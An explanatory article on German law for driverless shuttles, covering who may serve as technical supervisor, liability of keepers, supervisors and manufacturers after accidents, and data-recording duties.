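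Bitkom represents companies that would save money under this reading, but its argument is sound. Once the shuttle is in the bay, it doesn't block the lane or surprise anyone, and a truck sent out at rush hour would add to the traffic. The ministry explained the investigation and the manual driving without mentioning the removal duty, so its reasons don't counter the argument. The 2026 amendment left Section 14 unchanged. Replacing "road space" with "moving traffic" would settle the point and still oblige the keeper to clear a single-lane street.

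## Who may be a supervisor and who is liable

The 2022 ordinance sets strict rules about who may be a technical supervisor, the person who decides, for example, whether a blocked shuttle can cross a solid line. If that decision leads to an accident, the supervisor will seldom have to pay, because an injured person can claim from the keeper without showing that anyone made a mistake, and the keeper's compulsory insurance also covers the supervisor.

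### A person, not a company

The Act reserves the role for a natural person because the government feared that a company's internal organization could interfere with the supervisor's duties. So when a shuttle stops, a particular person has to contact the passengers and cannot assume another department will do it.

Bitkom wants the law to accept companies as supervisors too, with employees performing different tasks on the company's behalf. Its model is the British "no user in charge" operator, a company responsible for vehicles that drive themselves with nobody in charge on board. Bitkom argues that the German rule combines tasks that need different qualifications. For example, assessing a maneuver takes different skills from calming a worried passenger.

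The keeper, usually a company, is already responsible for things that a company controls but an individual employee cannot, such as shift plans, software and the number of staff. It must also provide suitable rooms and computer systems. If a company became the supervisor as well, the law would still have to specify which employee must act when an alert arrives. Bitkom's model could work with such a rule, but would otherwise bring back the problem the government wanted to avoid.

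### What a supervisor needs

Section 14 of the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr has four requirements:

- The supervisor must have a degree in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, or be a state-certified technician in one of these fields.
- The supervisor must have completed the manufacturer's training for the vehicle.
- The supervisor must hold a valid driving licence of the class that matches the vehicle.
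- The supervisor must be reliable. The authority judges this from a certificate of good conduct and extracts from two driver registers.

A supervisor would need only an ordinary car licence for a shuttle with eight passenger seats, but a bus licence for a larger minibus. A person with more than three penalty points cannot be a supervisor, although German drivers lose their licence only at eight. The ordinance refers to points in the register of driving licences, which seems to be a mistake, because Germany records them in the register of driver fitness. This hardly matters, because the authority receives extracts from both registers.

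The list of accepted degrees does not include computer science, and long experience as a bus dispatcher would not replace a listed degree. The supervisor needs no professional experience, so a new graduate in aerospace engineering could start right after the manufacturer's course.

### Helpers without a degree

The supervisor may use helpers if the keeper consents. Helpers need three years' professional experience in transport or with motor vehicles, but no degree. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year in handling the vehicle and in any major changes to it. The training ends with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions, and the supervisor must document that the helper passed. Helpers who approve maneuvers or drive the vehicle manually also need a driving licence valid for that vehicle.

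An experienced dispatcher working as a helper could therefore approve the shuttle's pass around the van. The ordinance does not limit the number of helpers per supervisor or specify whether the supervisor must be in the same room. A keeper might put one engineer on duty with five helpers, but the engineer would still have to be reachable. An engineer asleep at home while the helpers ran the control center would hardly fit the Act's definition of a supervisor.

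The yearly training appears to apply only to helpers, while the supervisor has to complete the manufacturer's course just once. After a major software change, the helpers could therefore know the vehicle better than the supervisor does. A careful keeper would send the supervisor to the yearly course too.

### The dispute over qualifications

In its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwürfe des Bundesministeriums für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (February 2021), Germany's automotive industry association, the VDA, asked the transport ministry to reconsider the draft rules' qualification requirements because skilled workers are scarce and the draft combined demanding degrees with particular licence classes. The VDA also wanted to require advanced German (level C1) because talking to passengers would be one of the supervisor's main tasks. The ordinance contains no language requirement, so passengers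 could struggle to understand a supervisor who is otherwise well qualified.

Bitkom argues that a general degree does not prove that someone can work safely with a particular driving system. In its view, the degree requirement excludes capable staff and burdens manufacturers and keepers without measurably improving safety. Bitkom gives no figures for the cost.

A rough calculation suggests that the degree is not the main cost. A service that runs 18 hours a day must staff the supervisor's desk for 126 hours a week, which takes about four full-time employees, allowing for leave and training. Suppose a supervisor with a degree costs the keeper €80,000 a year and one without costs €60,000.

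| Fleet sharing one desk | Yearly cost per shuttle with degrees | Yearly cost per shuttle without degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 shuttles | €80,000 | €60,000 |
| 20 shuttles | €16,000 | €12,000 |

The salaries are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on them. Dropping the degree requirement cuts the cost per shuttle by a quarter, while having one supervisor oversee 20 shuttles instead of four cuts it by 80%, provided that one person can handle the requests. The shortage of engineers may be a more serious problem than the cost, since a small town cannot solve it by paying slightly more.

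At the transport committee's hearing on 3 May 2021, Andreas Wagner of the Left expected driverless buses to save little or nothing on staff because other people would have to supervise them, according to the Bundestag's *Redigiertes Wortprotokoll der 111. Sitzung* (2021). Barbara Lenz of the German Aerospace Center expected a clear reduction in costs. Four shuttles with drivers would need about 16 people for the same 18-hour service, so Lenz seems right as long as the shuttles share a supervisor. Field crews and daily vehicle checks would reduce the saving.

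The argument for keeping the degree requirement is that part of the job is technical. A supervisor has to evaluate fault signals and investigate why a vehicle stopped, and an engineer is more likely to recognize that restarting a failed radar sensor has not repaired it. Germany also has no experience yet with regular service, and it is easier to relax a strict requirement after some experience than to tighten a loose one after an accident.

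However, an engineering degree helps little in judging whether there is room to pass a van, and it does not keep a supervisor alert. Katharina Seifert, also of the German Aerospace Center, told the Bundestag committee that people get tired and inattentive, and called for careful design of the supervisor's workplace. The center's later experiment with a control desk does not show whether a degree helps, because all 34 participants had backgrounds that met the legal criteria and there was no comparison group without degrees.

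It would make sense to require an engineer for faults and restarts and to let trained operators handle routine maneuvers and passengers. The rule on helpers already comes close to this, so the ministry would mainly need to clarify when the engineer must be involved. The May 2026 amendment kept all four requirements.

### Who pays after an accident

Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a motor vehicle liable if its operation kills or injures somebody or damages property. This is strict liability, so it does not depend on fault. Against a claim by a pedestrian or cyclist, the keeper's main defense is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event from outside that nobody could have prevented. A software error does not qualify because it comes from inside the vehicle.

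The 2021 reform extended this protection in two ways. The Act normally exempts vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h from strict liability, but the exemption no longer covers driverless vehicles in autonomous operation. Without this change, the keepers of many slow shuttles would have escaped strict liability. The limits on strict liability are also twice the usual ones, at €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident and €2 million for property damage.

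The supervisor is liable only under general tort law, so the injured person has to prove that the supervisor's negligence caused the harm. By contrast, the Act presumes that a conventional driver was at fault. Marion Jungbluth of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations called this inconsistent at the Bundestag hearing, since the person closest to the driving is not liable under the Act. But the supervisor has not been watching the trip and may know only what the vehicle has sent, so presuming fault would be harsh. It would also seldom help the injured person, who can already claim from the keeper.

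Compulsory insurance further reduces the difference between keeper and supervisor. The keeper cannot register the vehicle without liability insurance, and since 2021 this insurance has had to cover the supervisor too. An injured person can claim directly from the insurer. Proving the supervisor's negligence matters mainly when the damage exceeds the limits on strict liability, because liability for negligence has no such limits.

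The law is less clear about when the keeper is liable for the supervisor's mistakes. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, point out that a supervisor could be either of two kinds of assistant under the Civil Code. If the supervisor helps the keeper fulfil an existing obligation, the keeper is responsible for the supervisor's fault as if it were the keeper's own. If the supervisor merely carries out a task for the keeper, the keeper can avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the person carefully. Which rule applies may depend on who is injured, since the first fits a paying passenger, who has a contract with the operator, while the second is a better fit for a cyclist, who has none.

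The manufacturer is liable if a defect in the vehicle caused the harm. Under product liability law, the injured person must prove the defect but not negligence. A product is defective if it is less safe than people may legitimately expect. It is hard to decide how safe people may legitimately expect a driverless vehicle to be.

Schwartz (2025), a law dissertation titled *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, sets out several possible standards for judging whether a self-driving vehicle is defective, including comparison with a human driver and comparison with other systems on the market. A shuttle that brakes half a second sooner than an attentive person but a second later than the best competing system would be safe by the first standard but might be defective by the second. A purely human standard would become too lenient as the technology improved, while measuring every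 vehicle against the best one would make nearly all the others defective.

Schwartz also discusses whether software counts as a product, and how to treat updates and systems that change as they learn. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product.

A keeper might not be liable if a hacker takes over the vehicle. The Act releases keepers from liability when somebody uses their vehicle without permission, unless their negligence made this possible. The rule was written with car thieves in mind, and Schwartz discusses applying it to a "virtual joyride". If it covers hackers, a pedestrian injured by a hijacked shuttle might have to show that the keeper had neglected the shuttle's security, which would be hard without access to the keeper's systems.

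### Should the manufacturer pay first?

At the Bundestag hearing, Jungbluth proposed reordering liability so that the manufacturer would carry most of it, followed by the supervisor, and the keeper would pay only as a last resort. Jungbluth argued that safety increasingly depends on software, which the manufacturer controls. The draft expressly addressed a keeper's failure to install an update but had no matching rule for a manufacturer that failed to provide one.

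The VDA wanted to keep the existing product liability rules, which it considered a fair balance of interests. Bitkom has since suggested giving the fleet operator the main responsibility, because the operator controls maintenance, monitoring and interventions. Bitkom would keep this responsibility separate from the manufacturer's product liability.

When Parliament passed the bill 17 days after the hearing, it left the keeper as the first party liable. This helps injured people, who can identify the keeper from the number plate and do not need to prove a software defect. Once the keeper's insurer has paid, it can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Jungbluth's objection still applies at that stage, because if the insurer cannot prove a defect, the manufacturer pays nothing and has less reason to prevent further accidents.

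### A cyclist on the oncoming side

Suppose the supervisor approves the pass around the van, and the shuttle hits an oncoming cyclist while across the solid line. The keeper's insurer pays the cyclist, whether or not the supervisor made a mistake. The payment falls if the cyclist was partly to blame, for instance by riding without lights at night. A cyclist with €100,000 in damages and 25% of the blame would receive €75,000.

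Whether the supervisor was negligent depends on what the screen showed. If the cyclist was clearly visible and close, the supervisor should have waited or refused. If the cyclist came into view only later, the supervisor may have done nothing wrong, because the shuttle has to check for traffic before pulling out and keep avoiding collisions during the maneuver. If it failed to do so, that would point to a defect. The supervisor could also have been negligent and the shuttle defective, in which case the cyclist could claim the full compensation from any of those liable, who would then divide the cost among themselves.

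The times in the vehicle's records would help show whether the supervisor could have seen the cyclist. If the approval came at 14:09:25 and the collision at 14:09:33, a cyclist riding at 18 km/h would have been 40 meters from the collision point when the supervisor gave approval. An investigator could then check whether the camera would have shown a cyclist at that distance. The acceleration data would show whether the shuttle braked, and the software version would show whether the manufacturer had already corrected the same error in an update.

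### A car runs into the waiting shuttle

Suppose the supervisor takes ten minutes to answer. In the eighth minute, while the shuttle is still stopped behind the van with its hazard lights on, a car hits it from behind.

The car's insurer will probably pay most of the damage, since drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see, and German courts usually presume that a driver who hits a vehicle from behind was at fault. The shuttle's keeper may be liable for a share, because a vehicle standing in a traffic lane still counts as in operation. If a court set that share at 25% and the damage to the car was €12,000, the shuttle's insurer would pay €3,000. Injured shuttle passengers could claim in full from either vehicle's insurer, and the two insurers would then divide the cost between them.

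When two motor vehicles collide, one keeper can avoid liability to the other by showing that even an ideal driver could not have prevented the accident. Schwartz examines how to apply this test to a vehicle without a driver. An ideal human driver might have passed the van within a minute and been gone by the eighth, but an ideal driverless vehicle would have had to wait because the law forbids it to pass without approval. Comparing the shuttle with a human driver seems fairer to the motorist, who should not bear the cost of a delay that arises only because the shuttle has no driver.

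The supervisor is liable for the delay only if the supervisor was at fault and the delay was a cause of the crash. If the car had hit the shuttle after 20 seconds, even a prompt answer would have come too late. Because the crash happened in the eighth minute, a prompt approval would probably have prevented it. But a supervisor who was handling a medical emergency in another shuttle was not negligent. The keeper might be negligent if it had put one person in charge of more vehicles than anyone could manage.

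The vehicle's records would show when the shuttle stopped and when any approval came, but not necessarily when it sent a request for help. The control center's logs could provide that time and show what the supervisor was doing while the shuttle waited, but Section 1g does not expressly require the keeper to store them.

### Whose data, and what is missing

Kleemann and Arzt count 13 types of data that Section 1g requires the keeper to store. These include times, speed, acceleration, the vehicle's position, the weather, the quality of the radio link and the commands sent to the vehicle. The keeper must store them when, for example, the supervisor intervenes, an accident happens or something disrupts the service. The draft listed near-accidents but not accidents. The VDA pointed out the omission, and the enacted text includes both.

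Kleemann and Arzt object that the duty to store data falls on the keeper although the manufacturer chooses the components and interfaces. The VDA made the same point about the draft. Section 1g partly addresses this objection by requiring the manufacturer to equip the vehicle so that the keeper can store the data. The keeper still depends on the manufacturer for a format that others can read.

More importantly, the list does not expressly include camera images or the objects the vehicle detected. Without them, it may be impossible to tell whether the supervisor could see the cyclist or whether the shuttle's software detected the cyclist. Before the vote, Jürgen Bönninger, who headed a company that develops vehicle inspection methods, told the Bundestag committee that the bill left out data on the surroundings, such as whether a traffic light had been red or how far away other vehicles were.

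Bitkom now proposes a brief recording that starts when an accident or similar event occurs and is used to reconstruct it, because a driverless vehicle has no driver who can testify. The recording would be most useful if it included the picture on the supervisor's screen, since that may differ from what the cameras captured. It should also begin earlier, when the supervisor opens a request, because the decisive moment has passed by the time of the crash. Recording only these short periods would limit the intrusion on passers-by.

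Injured people have a right to the stored data they need for their claims. They should not wait too long to request it, because Bitkom says the ordinance does not specify how long operators must keep operating data.

### Other objections from 2021

Several experts at the hearing criticized other parts of the bill. The table compares some of the objections in the Bundestag transcript with the rules now in force.

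| Objection | Rules now in force |
|---|---|
| Martin Schmitz, for the transit companies, considered one supervisor per vehicle too strict | One supervisor may look after several vehicles |
| Walter Eichendorf, for the German Road Safety Council, missed a definition of the supervisor's tasks, which would make liability hard to settle | The Act lists the tasks and includes a duty to assess maneuvers; the ordinance adds the investigation after a stop |
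| Bönninger and Eichendorf wanted independent checks of the manufacturer's declaration | The KBA examines the documents and tests the vehicle, or has outside experts do so |
| Jungbluth wanted the law to cover only commercial keepers | Private owners may be keepers, with almost the same duties |

Kleemann and Arzt also question the government's reason for having a supervisor at all. They found that the 2018 United Nations resolution does not clearly say that a person at any distance from the vehicle may deactivate it. The resolution recommends that automated systems allow safe deactivation, but its advice about people is for the users of a vehicle, which more naturally means its occupants than somebody in a control center. They concluded that the government may have gone beyond the text. Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention has since made this dispute less important.

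### Could a private owner be a keeper?

Kleemann and Arzt write that a private person who wants a car only for personal use could hardly meet the keeper's duties. The ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr supports this view. Every day before the car drives itself, the keeper must have someone test-drive it and then check the brakes, steering, lights, tires, chassis, sensors and safety systems. The person responsible must be a master vehicle mechanic, or an engineer or technician with at least three years of relevant work, and must have completed the manufacturer's training. The car needs a full examination every 90 days and an official inspection every six months. The keeper must also get an operating area approved and appoint a qualified supervisor.

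At the Bundestag hearing, Jungbluth described a consumer who spends €150,000 on such a car and is then appalled by these tasks. Jungbluth guessed that professional supervision might cost €1,000 a month, although manufacturers would probably offer a package. Lenz and Peter Liggesmeyer, a software engineering researcher, nevertheless advised against excluding private cars. Lenz argued that the approved operating areas already limited the technology enough, and that excluding one kind of vehicle could hold back its development.

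The government replied that it did not expect private keepers any time soon, which explains why it wrote the duties for companies but does not help an owner who wants such a car. The manufacturer could provide supervision as part of a package, because the supervisor does not have to be the keeper's employee. The daily check is harder to outsource, since a mechanic would have to come to the car every morning or the car would have to spend the night at a depot.

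Even if Germany dropped the daily check, private use would require many supervisors. Arno Klare, a Social Democratic member of the committee, asked how much supervision would be needed if a third of Berlin's 1.3 million cars drove themselves. If one in ten of them was on the road and each supervisor could oversee 25, Berlin would need about 1,700 supervisors on duty at once. Under Section 14, each would have to be an engineer or certified technician, unless helpers did much of the work.
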